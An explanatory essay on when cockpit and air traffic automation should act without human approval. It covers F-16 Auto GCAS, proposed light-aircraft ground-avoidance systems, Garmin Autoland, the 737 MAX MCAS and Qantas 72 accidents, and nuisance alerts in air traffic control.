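In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness in an F-16 during a turn of more than 8 g. The aircraft fell from an altitude of over three miles to below 4,400 feet within seconds, while the instructor, in another jet, repeatedly radioed "Two recover". According to Shapiro's *Point of Recovery*, the student had less than four seconds to live when the F-16 automatically rolled upright and pulled into a 5 g climb. The student woke up during the climb and pulled harder. Until he watched the cockpit recording, the instructor did not know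 whether the student or the computer had saved the aircraft.

In the earlier decision rule, an unconscious pilot in effect rejects every alert, whether false or true (r = w = 1), so a system that needs approval provides no more protection than having no system.

A working automatic recovery system existed by the early 1990s, but the Air Force halted the programme, partly because of how analysts had read the accident data. In 2003 Pete Mapes, an Air Force pilot and physician, found that the analysis had left out flying hours, so nobody could calculate accident rates. He added them and found that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft happened because pilots reacted too slowly or could not react, rather than because of combat or mechanical failure. His calculation that each dollar spent on automatic recovery would save $65 worth of aircraft helped to persuade the Pentagon.

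### How Auto GCAS recovers the aircraft

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) entered service on F-16s in late 2014. In *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test*, Whitcomb, Processor and colleagues (2011) argued that any further large fall in accidents would need a system that takes control, flies the aircraft out of danger and then returns control to the pilot.

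The aircraft carries a digital map of terrain heights and finds its position by GPS. A computer continuously predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began at that moment, and compares it with the ground ahead. As the margin shrinks, two chevrons move towards each other on the head-up display, the glass screen in front of the pilot. An attentive pilot can see that the automatic recovery is about to start and pull up first.

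If the pilot does nothing, the autopilot takes over as soon as the predicted path touches the terrain profile. It first rolls the aircraft upright with its wings level, because pulling up while upside down would steer it into the ground. It then pulls up at about 5 g until the aircraft is clear of the ground and returns control to the pilot. A pilot who is conscious but disoriented can also start an automatic recovery manually.

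The hard pull lets the system wait until very late. For an aircraft diving at speed v and angle γ, a pull of n times gravity (g) costs roughly this much height:

h = v²·(1 − cos γ) / [g·(n − 1)]

In a 30-degree dive at 820 feet per second (about 485 knots), an aircraft loses about 700 feet of altitude in a 5 g pull-up and about 2,800 feet in a 2 g pull-up. An autopilot limited to 2 g would therefore have to act much earlier, often while the pilot still had a sound plan for avoiding the ground.

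### Why avoiding the ground comes last

The designers of Auto GCAS ranked three rules:

1. Do no harm. The system must not make the aircraft lose control, exceed the limits of the aircraft or the pilot, or put either in danger.
2. Do not impede. Pilots must be able to fly low, attack ground targets, dogfight and fly in close formation without interference.
3. Avoid collision with the ground.

Putting pilots' convenience ahead of crash prevention can prevent more crashes overall, because pilots can switch Auto GCAS off if it annoys them. Suppose one design would prevent 98% of crashes when on, but annoys pilots so much that they switch it off on a fifth of flights. If crashes are equally likely on all flights, it prevents about 78% of them. A design that prevents only 90% but always stays on would prevent more. Unneeded recoveries can also be dangerous, for example when another aircraft is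 flying a few yards away.

The second rule needed a definition of "too early". Previous designs had used height above the ground, but a pilot at 500 feet has less time to react in a steep dive than in level flight, so the Auto GCAS team used time instead. In flight tests, pilots flew towards terrain in various conditions and pulled up when they reached their limit of comfort. They then rated how anxious they had been when they pulled up, which showed whether they had done so earlier or later than they intended.

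From these tests, the team derived what they called a nuisance budget, the interval within which Auto GCAS has to act. It begins when pilots would no longer consider a recovery premature and ends when the aircraft's hardest pull-up would only just clear the ground. Lyons and colleagues report that a single equation approximates the timing and holds for different aircraft because the calculated recovery already accounts for each aircraft's performance.

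The nuisance budget partly replaces pilot approval. Thirty seconds before impact, the pilot may well have seen the mountain and intend to turn. If the pilot has not pulled up by the time an attentive pilot would have, they probably have not seen the ground or cannot react. Waiting therefore raises p, the probability in the decision rule that the hazard is real, without requiring a reply from the pilot.

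Lyons and colleagues then interviewed 15 test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base about what had made them trust or distrust the system. The interviews lasted 20 to 60 minutes and followed an online survey. The absence of false alarms mattered most to the pilots. They also valued the system's record in tests, the warning from the chevrons, and the recovery's similarity to the one they had learned to fly themselves.

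These were volunteers from a small group who had spent a lot of time with Auto GCAS, so their trust is weaker evidence that a squadron pilot would trust it on first use. They had good reason to trust it. According to Shapiro, by the autumn of 2010 the test programme had flown 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 flights without a failure. That record suggests the true failure rate in similar conditions is probably below about 0.2%.

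Pilots can also trust Auto GCAS too much. Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots who expect it to save them might fly more aggressively, and that the chevrons could help them do so by showing how close to the ground they can get. The estimated benefits assume that pilots will fly as they did before.

### What the pilot can still override

Test pilots initially insisted on being able to override the system at any time, and the engineers of an earlier prototype let them. In lessons collected by NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, Mark Skoog, who worked on the tests, said that even a slight push in the wrong direction during a recovery sent the aircraft below its minimum altitude. A 0.3-second override could make the aircraft lose hundreds of feet. This is plausible, since an aircraft descending at 700 feet per second falls 210 feet in that time and keeps falling while the autopilot re-establishes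 the pull-up.

The tests, and discussions with F-22 test pilots, changed the pilots' minds. During a recovery, the pilot now has no control over roll or yaw but can pull harder, up to the aircraft's aerodynamic limits. The pilot can also end the recovery at any time by pressing a paddle switch at the base of the stick or pushing the stick with 19 pounds of force.

Pilots could thus no longer adjust most of the manoeuvre, but they could still cancel it. This seems right for a disoriented pilot, whose small corrections are likely to be wrong and may not be deliberate. (Automatic responses to RAs follow a similar principle.) The remaining danger is that a disoriented pilot could deliberately cancel a correct recovery.

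Lockheed Martin's *Saving the Good Guys with Auto GCAS Technology* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s in 12 incidents. The Air Force Research Laboratory, which helped to develop the system, counts 12 pilots and 11 aircraft in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*. Neither organisation dates its count. In 2012 the Air Force expected to save 10 people and 14 aircraft over the F-16's remaining life, and both counts already exceed the expected number of people. Some of the pilots might have woken up or recovered in time without the system, but that is hard to believe in cases like the student's in 2016.

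### A version for light aircraft

Small private aircraft crash far more often than airliners, and few have even a terrain warning system. Hook, Urban and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System Within NASA’s Expandable Vehicle Autonomy*, cite an estimate that automatic ground avoidance could prevent up to 26.2% of fatal accidents in American general aviation, or about 110 deaths a year.

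*14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, July 2024) proposes how regulators could certify such a system for single-engine piston aircraft of up to 6,000 pounds. The FAA-sponsored team drew on 53 test sorties (61.3 flight hours) in an aircraft that combined NASA's collision avoidance software with a commercial autopilot and autothrottle. The aircraft avoided the ground in re-creations of real accidents, with few nuisance activations, but the team also found critical deficiencies in the software.

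Ordinary autopilots pull less than 2 g, which is less of an obstacle than it had seemed because light aircraft are slow and the height lost depends on the square of the speed. An aircraft pulling 2 g at 100 knots in the same 30-degree dive loses only about 120 feet. The software can also fly either a straight climb or a climbing turn to the left or right. It waits until only one of the three would still avoid the ground, then flies that one.

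The team proposed limits on how often the system may go wrong:

| Event | Proposed limit |
|---|---|
| Nuisance activation while cruising at least 1,000 feet above mountainous terrain | 1 per 1,000 flight hours |
| Nuisance activation while flying continuously at minimum clearance (500 feet in cruise) over mountainous terrain | 1 per 10 flight hours |
| Activation that creates a collision risk, near an airport | 1 per 10,000 flight hours |
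| Activation that creates a collision risk, en route | 1 per 100,000 flight hours |
| Failure to clear the ground | Probability of 1 in 1,000 |

The limits on harmful activations are looser than regulators would normally accept for such a serious failure. LeClair and colleagues took them from the rules for TCAS, and argue that a system that acts only when a crash is already likely can save lives even if it sometimes fails. They would judge it by its risk ratio, which counts both the crashes it causes and those it fails to prevent.

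The limits alone do not ensure that a system does more good than harm, though. American general aviation had 0.98 fatal accidents per 100,000 flight hours in 2019, the FAA's baseline year. If automatic ground avoidance prevented 26.2% of them, that would be about 0.26 fewer per 100,000 hours. A system that only just met the en-route limit would cause one harmful activation per 100,000 hours. On this rough comparison, it would prevent more fatal accidents than it caused only if fewer than about one in four of those activations ended in a fatal crash. At the limit for flight near airports, the figure would be about one in forty.

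Much therefore depends on the pilot's ability to stop a wrong recovery. The proposal requires a manual disconnect that returns control immediately. It also keeps the ground avoidance software separate from the autopilot's own limits, so that a faulty command cannot move the controls faster or further than the autopilot normally would. LeClair and colleagues expect pilots to recognise a wrong activation in clear daylight. The veto is least reliable in cloud, where pilots are most likely to need the system, because they would have to check other instruments first, with less margin for error.

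The 61.3 hours of flying also could not show that the software met these limits. To demonstrate even the limit of one nuisance activation per 1,000 hours with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 hours of flying without any nuisance activations. LeClair and colleagues accept that flight tests are not enough and call for Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer simulates a very large number of flights with randomly varied conditions.

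They also found that the existing standard for terrain warnings was a poor guide to when an automatic system should act. In a gentle cruise descent of 250 feet per minute, the standard requires a warning when the pilot still has about 51 seconds to start pulling up. The team considered 4 to 10 seconds acceptable for an unaware civilian pilot. Some activations that the test pilots called nuisances complied with the standard.

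Control should also return to the pilot differently in a light aircraft than in an F-16. The F-16's autopilot disengages after a recovery because its pilot probably wants to continue the mission. LeClair and colleagues recommend that a light aircraft's autopilot normally keep climbing on its current heading until the pilot takes over, since an inexperienced pilot who has just missed a mountain may still be confused. They advise against levelling off automatically because the same mountain could still be ahead.

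A follow-up study by Hook and colleagues at the University of Tulsa tested another version of the NASA software. In more than 60,000 simulated scenarios, the software activated 49,804 times and prevented a crash in 98.45% of those cases. It did slightly worse when it chose a left turn (96.61%) than a right turn (98.78%). The team had matched the software's predictions to the simulated aircraft, so it would probably do somewhat worse on real aircraft.

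To count nuisance activations, the researchers replayed real Cessna 172 flights made around Van Nuys, near Los Angeles, between January and April 2021. They reconstructed each aircraft's movements from its position broadcasts and checked when the software would have taken control. It would have done so 6,757 times in 3,377 flight hours, or about twice an hour. About 34% of flights would have had at least one activation, although none of the flights crashed.

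Most of the activations happened near runways, often while pilots practised landing and taking off again without stopping. The software already blocked activations directly over known runways, which had roughly halved the number in one month's data, but many occurred just outside the blocked areas. The count is somewhat inflated, because some activations resulted from errors in the recorded positions and others came during practice emergency landings, where the team thought they were justified. Still, two activations an hour is twenty times the loosest limit LeClair and colleagues had proposed, and an unwanted climb or turn just before landing could be dangerous.

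In most simulated recoveries, the aircraft cleared the ground by a comfortable margin, so the software could probably act later without many more crashes. Hook and colleagues suggest giving up a little protection to reduce nuisance activations, which reflects the same priorities the F-16's designers chose.

### Garmin Autoland and the Colorado landing

An automatic pull-up is not enough if the pilot is unconscious and nobody else aboard can fly. Garmin's Autoland, available on some light aircraft since 2020, flies to an airport and lands without human help. According to the aviation magazine Flying, it combines functions that Garmin already sold separately, such as automatic emergency descent and protection against loss of control, with an autothrottle and sensors for the flaps and landing gear. Garmin intended it mainly for passengers to switch on, but it can also start by itself.

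An automatic start relies on signs that the pilot may be incapacitated, and these can be misleading. On 20 December 2025, a King Air B200 turboprop took off from Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers. At about 23,000 feet it had "a rapid, uncommanded loss of pressurization", according to a statement from its operator, Buffalo River Aviation, in General Aviation News' *King Air lands itself at KBJC* (2025). The company's chief executive said Autoland activated by itself when the cabin altitude passed safe levels, according to Flying's *Garmin Autoland Passes First Real World Test*. The aircraft landed safely at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver, in what Garmin confirmed was Autoland's first use in a real emergency.

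Both pilots had put on oxygen masks and stayed conscious. AIN's *Emergency Autoland Reshapes Light Aircraft Market* (2026) reports that they could have taken over but chose to let Autoland finish the flight because they were in cloud and icing conditions over mountains. The operator called this a conservative judgment. It described a decision to leave Autoland in control, although the headline of AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision* could suggest that the pilots switched the system on.

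Autoland acts unless the pilots veto it, and it gives them far more time to do so than Auto GCAS does. An F-16 pilot has at most a few seconds to cancel a recovery. The King Air's pilots could put on their masks, consider the weather and terrain, and keep reconsidering during the descent. Autoland can allow this because it doesn't wait for the pilots to decide. If they had passed out before deciding, it would have continued to the runway.

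The more awkward problem in Colorado was that Autoland's automated messages wrongly reported that the pilots were incapacitated. Autoland broadcasts what the aircraft will do on air traffic control frequencies so that controllers can keep other aircraft out of the way. The FAA said that the pilot had lost communication with controllers, so they had little means of checking the report. Controllers should clear a path in either case, but if they believe that nobody aboard can fly, they will not expect a pilot to take over and change course.

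Garmin said the system had "performed as expected" and that the company was learning from the event. In February 2026 the FAA certified Autoland on the HondaJet Elite II, the first twin-engine jet to have it.

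## Automatic action on false data: the Boeing 737 MAX and Qantas Flight 72

The designers of Auto GCAS ranked doing no harm above avoiding the ground because an automatic system can also fly a sound aircraft into danger. On three airline flights between 2008 and 2019, flight control computers pushed the nose down because faulty data indicated a dangerously high angle of attack. Two of the aircraft, both Boeing 737 MAXs, crashed, killing all 346 people aboard. The third, an Airbus A330, landed with more than a hundred people injured. These flights make the best case for requiring a pilot's approval, since in all three the right decision would have been to reject the nose-down command.

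### What MCAS was for

Angle of attack is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If it becomes too large, the wing stalls, which means it loses much of its lift. The 737 MAX measures the angle with two sensors, one on each side of the fuselage.

The MAX has larger engines than the previous 737, and Boeing mounted them higher and farther forward. According to the FAA (2020), this makes the control column lighter near a stall or in tight turns than the regulations require. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to correct this. When the autopilot was off, the flaps were up and the angle of attack passed a threshold, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser (the small wing at the tail) to push the nose down, which made the column heavier. It moved the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees at 0.27 degrees per second, so a full activation took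 about nine seconds.

Airliners rarely fly at such high angles of attack, so MCAS should rarely have activated in normal service. But it relied on only one of the two angle-of-attack sensors, and each activation moved the stabiliser by the same amount regardless of its current position. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with the electric trim switches on the control wheel. When they released the switches, MCAS reset, and it activated again five seconds later if the sensor still showed a high angle. If pilots did not counter them, two full activations would move the stabiliser from a typical take-off setting to near its nose-down limit. The FAA found that repeated activations could leave pilots unable to hold the nose up with the column alone.

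The pilots could therefore override MCAS, but only for five seconds. To stop it permanently, they had to use two cutout switches between the seats, which also disconnected the electric trim. They could then move the stabiliser only by turning a wheel by hand.

### Lion Air 610

The day before Lion Air flight 610 left Jakarta on 29 October 2018, mechanics replaced the aircraft's left angle-of-attack sensor with one that read 21 degrees too high. The installation test did not reveal the error. The times below are in UTC and come from the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the final report by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety investigator.

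| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 23:20:35 | As the nose wheel lifts off, the captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the column to warn of a stall, starts |
| 23:20:44 | The first officer announces that the two airspeed displays disagree |
| 23:21:12 | The first officer announces that the altitude displays disagree |
| 23:21:37 | The captain asks for the memorised steps for unreliable airspeed; the first officer does not respond |
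| 23:22:33 | The flaps are up, and automatic trim pushes the nose down for 10 seconds |
| 23:22:44 | The captain trims the nose up for 5 seconds while the flaps extend again |
| 23:25:17 | The first officer starts reading the checklist for unreliable airspeed, after struggling to find it |
| 23:25:27 | The flaps are up again, and MCAS resumes |
| 23:30:48 | The captain asks the first officer to take control |
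| 23:31:00 | Automatic trim pushes the nose down for 8 seconds; the first officer then trims up for 1 second |
| 23:31:27 | MCAS activates for another 8 seconds, with the first officer pulling at 82 pounds |
| 23:31:46 | The aircraft is descending at more than 10,000 feet per minute |
| 23:31:54 | The flight data recording ends |

Between 23:25:27 and the handover, MCAS activated 21 times, and the crew, mostly the captain, trimmed the nose back up each time. The captain was in effect vetoing the same action about four times a minute, while the first officer answered the radio and read a checklist that dealt with airspeed, not the stabiliser. After the first officer took over, the nose-down trim soon exceeded the corrections. In the last minute, the automatic system trimmed nose down for about 24 seconds and the first officer trimmed nose up for about 10.

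Another crew had experienced the same fault on the same aircraft the previous evening and landed safely. NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* describes how the captain noticed the automatic trimming and used the cutout switches to stop it. When he switched the trim back on, the problem returned almost immediately, so the crew switched it off again and trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight. They reported the disagreeing displays to the mechanics but, according to KNKT, did not mention the stick shaker or the cutout switches.

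The FAA took this flight as a sign that an average crew with no prior knowledge could diagnose and handle the fault. One success was weak evidence for that, especially since the next crew had failed.

### Ethiopian 302

In an emergency directive issued on 7 November 2018, the FAA described the symptoms and told crews to use the existing runaway stabiliser procedure, including the cutout switches. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. This timeline comes from the *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) by Ethiopia's accident investigators, the EAIB.

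| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 05:38:44 | The left sensor starts to fail and soon reads 74.5 degrees, while the right never exceeds 15.3; the captain's stick shaker starts |
| 05:39:23 | The autopilot engages on the third attempt |
| 05:39:56 | The autopilot disconnects |
| 05:40:00 | With the flaps up, MCAS pushes the nose down for 9 seconds |
| 05:40:14 | The captain trims up for 2 seconds |
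| 05:40:22 | MCAS activates again |
| 05:40:28 | The captain trims up for 9 seconds, which cuts the activation short |
| 05:40:38 | After the first officer twice suggests it, the crew most likely move the cutout switches |
| 05:40:43 | MCAS issues a third command, but the stabiliser does not move |
| 05:41:21 | Airspeed passes 340 knots and the overspeed warning sounds |
| 05:43:21 | MCAS activates for about 5 seconds and moves the stabiliser |
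| 05:43:44 | The recordings end |

This crew reached the correct switches 38 seconds after MCAS first activated, with the stick shaker running and a ground proximity warning sounding. But by then the stabiliser was 3.3 units further nose down than at take-off (a full activation moves it about 2.5 units). Both pilots had to pull with forces between 80 and 110 pounds to keep the aircraft level.

Their speed made this worse. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* notes that the crew left the engines at take-off thrust and that the nose-down trim became harder, and then impossible, to oppose. The trim wheel is also harder to turn at high speed, and the FAA later added a checklist reminder that slowing down makes manual trimming easier.

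About 32 seconds before impact, the stabiliser responded to two brief inputs from the electric trim switches. The NTSB infers that the cutout switches were no longer in the cutout position. The crew may have reconnected the trim to relieve the control forces, but this would also have reconnected MCAS, which activated five seconds after the second input.

The investigators disagreed about how much the crew's actions mattered. The NTSB (2023) complained that the Ethiopian report paid too little attention to human performance. That complaint is fair if the purpose is to improve training, since the crew could have controlled the speed. But a design that needs pilots to manage thrust correctly while struggling to control the aircraft has little safety margin.

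### How quickly Boeing expected pilots to react

Boeing's safety assessment rated mistaken activation of MCAS as a "major" hazard, which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic" and carries less demanding requirements. The NTSB traced this rating to Boeing's assumptions that pilots would immediately trim away any unexpected force on the column and that, if the nose-down trimming continued, they would recognise a runaway stabiliser and follow the memorised procedure. FAA guidance allowed manufacturers to assume that pilots would respond immediately.

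Boeing had also tested pilots' responses in a simulator, where engineers moved the stabiliser at the rate and for the duration that MCAS would. The pilots felt the column grow heavy and saw the trim wheel turn. But the engineers did not simulate the sensor failure that would cause the movement, so the pilots did not have to deal with the stick shaker or with disagreeing airspeeds and altitudes. On each accident flight, one faulty sensor caused all of these as well as the trimming.

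The Lion Air captain trimmed roughly as Boeing had expected. He made the first correction 11 seconds after the automatic trim began, and during the long sequence of activations the crew usually interrupted MCAS within seven seconds. However, Boeing's assumption that the crew would recognise a runaway stabiliser proved wrong. The automatic trimming was not continuous, because it stopped each time the crew used the trim switches. Automatic stabiliser movement was also not suspicious in itself, since another function, speed trim, moves the stabiliser during ordinary manual flight. The FAA has since reworded the runaway stabiliser checklist to cover movement that is inappropriate for the flight conditions as well as continuous movement.

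The other alerts also gave the crews tasks that looked more urgent. A stick shaker suggests a stall, and disagreeing airspeeds call for their own checklist. The NTSB cites research in which competing alerts narrow people's attention and delay their responses or lead them to deal with the wrong problem first. The safety assessment had allowed almost no time for the decision, and the alerts that accompanied the fault made the decision slower. The NTSB asked the FAA to make manufacturers consider every alert that a failure could produce, and to develop standards for displays that would show pilots which action to take first.

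### What changed before the MAX flew again

The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019 and cleared it to return to service in November 2020. It required that, after any foreseeable failure of the stabiliser system, safe flight not depend on how quickly the crew carry out an emergency procedure.

MCAS now compares the two angle-of-attack sensors. If they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, the computers disable MCAS and speed trim for the rest of the flight and turn on a warning light. The sensors had differed by about 21 degrees on one accident flight and by as much as 59 on the other. The computers shut MCAS down because two readings aren't enough to determine which sensor is wrong. Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX* points out that this is acceptable because pilots can fly the aircraft without MCAS.

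MCAS can also activate only once each time the angle of attack becomes high, and using the trim switches no longer resets it. A separate limit stops MCAS from moving the stabiliser so far that the pilots could not control the aircraft with the column alone.

The limits on MCAS matter because comparing the sensors does not protect against every failure. If the computers detect an electrical failure in one sensor, MCAS continues to operate using the other. An undetected fault in the remaining sensor could then trigger MCAS, but only for one activation of at most 2.5 degrees. The FAA considers two such failures on one flight extremely improbable.

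Boeing also made changes less directly related to MCAS. The flight control computers now check each other's trim commands, because the review had found another unlikely failure that required pilots to respond quickly. The alert for disagreeing angle-of-attack sensors became standard; previously, it had worked only if the airline had chosen an optional gauge. Boeing revised or added eight procedures, and the FAA required special training that covers MCAS.

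If MCAS had needed consent before every activation, both aircraft would probably have survived. The pilots were too busy to answer a request, and without an answer the stabiliser would have stayed where it was. If they had considered the request, they might have wrongly approved it, because the stick shaker and low-speed warning on the captain's side both seemed to support pushing the nose down, and both came from the same bad sensor.

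Requiring the pilot's consent would also have made MCAS nearly useless. MCAS makes the column heavier while the pilot is pulling, and a pilot in a steep turn close to a stall can't be expected to answer a prompt. Under the decision rule from the first section, even a mediocre human check would have been worthwhile for the original MCAS, because F, the loss from acting on a false alert, could be the whole aircraft, while failing to act on a true one usually left the pilot with a lighter column than the rules allow. But comparing the sensors prevents most false activations, and the limits on MCAS reduce F to a column that is heavy for a while. Approval would then prevent very little further loss, so the limits do the same job without the delay.

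### Qantas 72

The Airbus A330 already compared data from its three air data inertial reference units, which supply the flight control computers with measurements such as speed, altitude and angle of attack. On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when one of the units began to produce intermittent spikes of wrong data. The autopilot disconnected and the crew received a stream of mostly spurious warnings. Two minutes later, the flight control computers responded to spikes in the angle-of-attack data by commanding the aircraft to pitch down, according to *In-flight upset* (2011), the final report of the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB).

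The command lasted less than two seconds, but it threw unbelted people against the ceiling. A second, smaller pitch-down followed. Australian Aviation's *Computer fault blamed for QF72 Qantas nose dive* (2011) reports that 119 of the 315 people aboard were injured. The crew diverted to Learmonth and landed about an hour after the upset.

The computers were supposed to filter out spikes in angle-of-attack data. When one reading jumped away from the others, they used the last good value for 1.2 seconds and then returned to live data. Another spike at that moment could be accepted as a real measurement. According to the ATSB findings quoted in flyingpenguin's *Final ATSB Report on 2008 Qantas flight QF72*, Flight 72 was the only known case in more than 28 million flight hours on A330s and A340s in which the flaw led to a pitch-down. Airbus redesigned the algorithm.

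Requiring the pilots' consent would probably have prevented the injuries here too. The aircraft was in steady cruise, and after two minutes of false warnings the pilots had good reason to distrust any command the computers proposed. A veto would not have helped unless the computers had delayed the command to allow time for it, because nobody can assess and cancel a command that lasts only two seconds.

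But the same protection exists to prevent real stalls, and eight months later another A330 crashed after losing it. Air France flight 447 lost reliable airspeed readings over the Atlantic when its speed probes became blocked. The computers responded to the conflicting data by withdrawing the stall protection and leaving the pilots to fly the aircraft, which they stalled. All 228 people aboard died. The NTSB compares that crew's difficulties with those on the two MAX flights, because in all three cases a burst of messages did not lead the pilots to the right procedure. Switching off an automatic function when sensors disagree therefore works much better for MCAS, which the aircraft can do without, than for stall protection.

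If the protection prevented even one fatal stall in those 28 million hours, it probably prevented more harm than the Qantas upset caused. A rule that made it wait for human approval could easily have done more harm than good.

### Approval, disclosure and override

Boeing also left MCAS out of the flight manual. The Congressional Research Service's *Boeing 737 Max to Fly Again, Clouded by Certification Concerns* adds that the company had not advised airlines to train pilots on how MCAS worked or how to disable it. Pilots can hardly supervise a system they don't know exists. An MCAS that asked for consent would have had the same problem, because a prompt from an unfamiliar system amid several other alerts gives the crew very little to base an answer on.

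Disclosure was not enough, though, because the Ethiopian crew crashed after the FAA had published the symptoms and the remedy, while the crew who saved the Lion Air aircraft the night before it crashed had no training on MCAS. Three flights cannot settle the matter, but the aircraft's trim when the crew cut the power seems to have been at least as important as what they had been told. The earlier Lion Air crew had countered several MCAS activations before they cut power to the trim motor. The Ethiopian crew cut it with the stabiliser still well out of position, and so lost the motor that could have moved it back. The revised checklist includes using electric trim to reduce the force on the column. Separate controls for MCAS and the trim motor would have been a simpler solution, since the crew could then have stopped MCAS and still used the motor.

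The MAX accidents also give only mixed support to a general rule that automation should wait for pilot approval. Boeing wrongly relied on pilots to recognise a problem among several alerts and respond correctly within seconds. A system that waits for approval relies on the same thing whenever the hazard is real. If MCAS had needed approval, a missed reply would have done little harm, but a crew who could not identify a runaway stabiliser in time might be just as slow to approve an automatic manoeuvre to avoid a mountain.

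## False and unwanted alarms in control rooms and cockpits

The false warnings on the two 737 MAX flights came in rare emergencies, but unneeded alerts are routine in air traffic control rooms. Controllers usually take no action on them. That is often the right decision, but controllers still have to notice any alerts that require action. Airline pilots increasingly have the same problem because interference with satellite navigation sets off false terrain warnings.

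### Alerts that a controller has to pass on

American controllers work with two main safety alerts. Conflict alert is the American version of the short term conflict alert described earlier. The minimum safe altitude warning (MSAW) warns that an aircraft is, or soon will be, too low to pass safely over the hills, buildings or masts in the area.

NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2006) describes the altitude warning program used near airports. The program divided the ground into squares two nautical miles across, each with its own minimum altitude. It raised an alert when an aircraft came within 500 feet of that minimum, or was likely to come within 300 feet of it in the next 30 seconds. The letters "LA" flashed beside the aircraft on the radar screen and a tone sounded, usually for five seconds. Centres that handled cruising traffic had flashing text but no tone.

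Neither alert goes to the cockpit. Under FAA rules, a controller who judges an aircraft dangerously close to terrain or another aircraft must warn the crew as a first priority, and the pilot alone then decides what to do.

### Why controllers ignore most alerts

In 2006 FAA managers asked for a study of safety alerts because controllers seemed not to have responded properly in a mid-air collision and a near miss with an antenna. Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai (2007), in *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, matched 607 conflict alerts and 178 altitude warnings with recordings of what controllers said to pilots and to each other. The alerts came from en route centres, which handle cruising traffic, and terminal facilities, which handle traffic near airports.

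| Alert | Number examined | No response | Gave no useful information (upper estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict alert, en route | 231 | 62% | 87% |
| Altitude warning, en route | 46 | 91% | 97% |
| Conflict alert, terminal | 376 | 44% | 81% |
| Altitude warning, terminal | 132 | 61% | 87% |

None of the unanswered alerts led to an operational error, the FAA's term for a controller letting an aircraft get closer to another aircraft or to an obstacle than the rules allow.

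Many alerts required no action. About half of the aircraft in en route conflict alerts had a special status. They included military aircraft in reserved airspace and training flights whose manoeuvres the controller had already agreed. A pilot may also have promised to keep clear of the other aircraft by sight, which the program cannot detect. Or two aircraft may be heading for the same point, and the program does not account for a turn that one of them will make in 12 seconds. Almost a third of en route conflict alerts ended within a single 12-second radar update, too soon for any response to have taken effect.

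Of the aircraft that received a response from controllers, about two-thirds received it before the alert, and the last column of the table counts those alerts as unnecessary too. For en route conflict alerts, adding two-thirds of the 38% with a response to the 62% without one gives about 87%. That figure is probably too high, since an alert can usefully confirm that the controller was right to act. The lower figures count only alerts without a response, but they wrongly include any that the controller missed and that happened to end harmlessly. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, used the lower figures as their estimate.

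Controllers who acted only after a conflict alert took a median of 78 seconds to tell a pilot about the other traffic, and 88 seconds to give an instruction such as a turn. They were presumably waiting to see whether the conflict would resolve itself, because an instruction changes a route and may create a new conflict elsewhere. They gave instructions sooner after altitude warnings, with a median delay of 38 seconds, though that median comes from only nine cases.

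These controllers had a high r in the earlier decision rule, meaning they were very good at rejecting alerts that needed no action. The data are much less informative about w, the share of true alerts they would reject. Allendoerfer and colleagues also checked a larger sample of 2,053 alerts and found no operational errors. If alerts are independent, that puts the chance of an alert ending in an error below about 1 in 700. A failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would still matter a great deal, but a sample of this size would probably not reveal it.

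### Evidence for and against a cry-wolf effect

People who hear many false alerts may respond late, or not at all, to a true one. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect. In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), Wickens, Rice and colleagues looked for it in radar tracks from 497 conflict alerts at five facilities. They determined whether each alert was true, whether an aircraft changed its path in response, and how quickly. Of the alerts, 47% were false. Facilities with a higher share of false alerts did not have more missed responses to true alerts, slower responses or more losses of separation.

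This evidence is good in that it comes from working controllers and real traffic, but it covers only five facilities. If each counts as one data point, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily miss a moderate effect. The study may also not be independent of the FAA's analysis, which Wickens commented on and which also drew on five en route centres.

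The controllers' habits may explain the result. Wickens and colleagues found, as the FAA team had, that controllers often acted before the alert. They were watching the traffic and seldom needed an alert to find a conflict. A cry-wolf effect would do most harm when a controller has overlooked something, and those cases are too rare to affect the averages much.

Evidence from other fields is stronger. Allendoerfer and colleagues review experiments in which frequent false alarms made people slower and less accurate when a real one came. They describe a study of operating theatres in which anaesthetists acted on only 3.4% of alarms. They also cite work by Wickens and Dixon suggesting that people do better without an automated aid if it is right less than 70% of the time. From this they conclude that air traffic alerts would need to improve dramatically before anyone could say they help much.

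That conclusion seems too strong. Because collisions are so rare, even an excellent detector would fall well short of 70%, and an alert that interrupts people thousands of times can be worth having if it prevents one disaster. Missed hazards may also do more harm than false alarms. In the experiment in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, a system that gave four false alarms for every miss improved accuracy and performance on a second task, while systems prone to misses appeared to harm performance.

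Accident investigators, by contrast, have found cases in which controllers missed warnings. On 8 February 2006 two Cessnas collided near San Diego, killing all three people aboard. A conflict alert had been on controllers' screens for about 40 seconds, and its tone is audible in the background of a controller's radio call. The three controllers at the positions that displayed the alert told the NTSB that they had neither seen nor heard it. Controllers in this and similar cases repeatedly told investigators that they had missed warnings because of nuisance alarms. They may well have been right, but investigators rarely meet the controllers who responded properly, and a controller who has missed a warning has a reason to blame the equipment.

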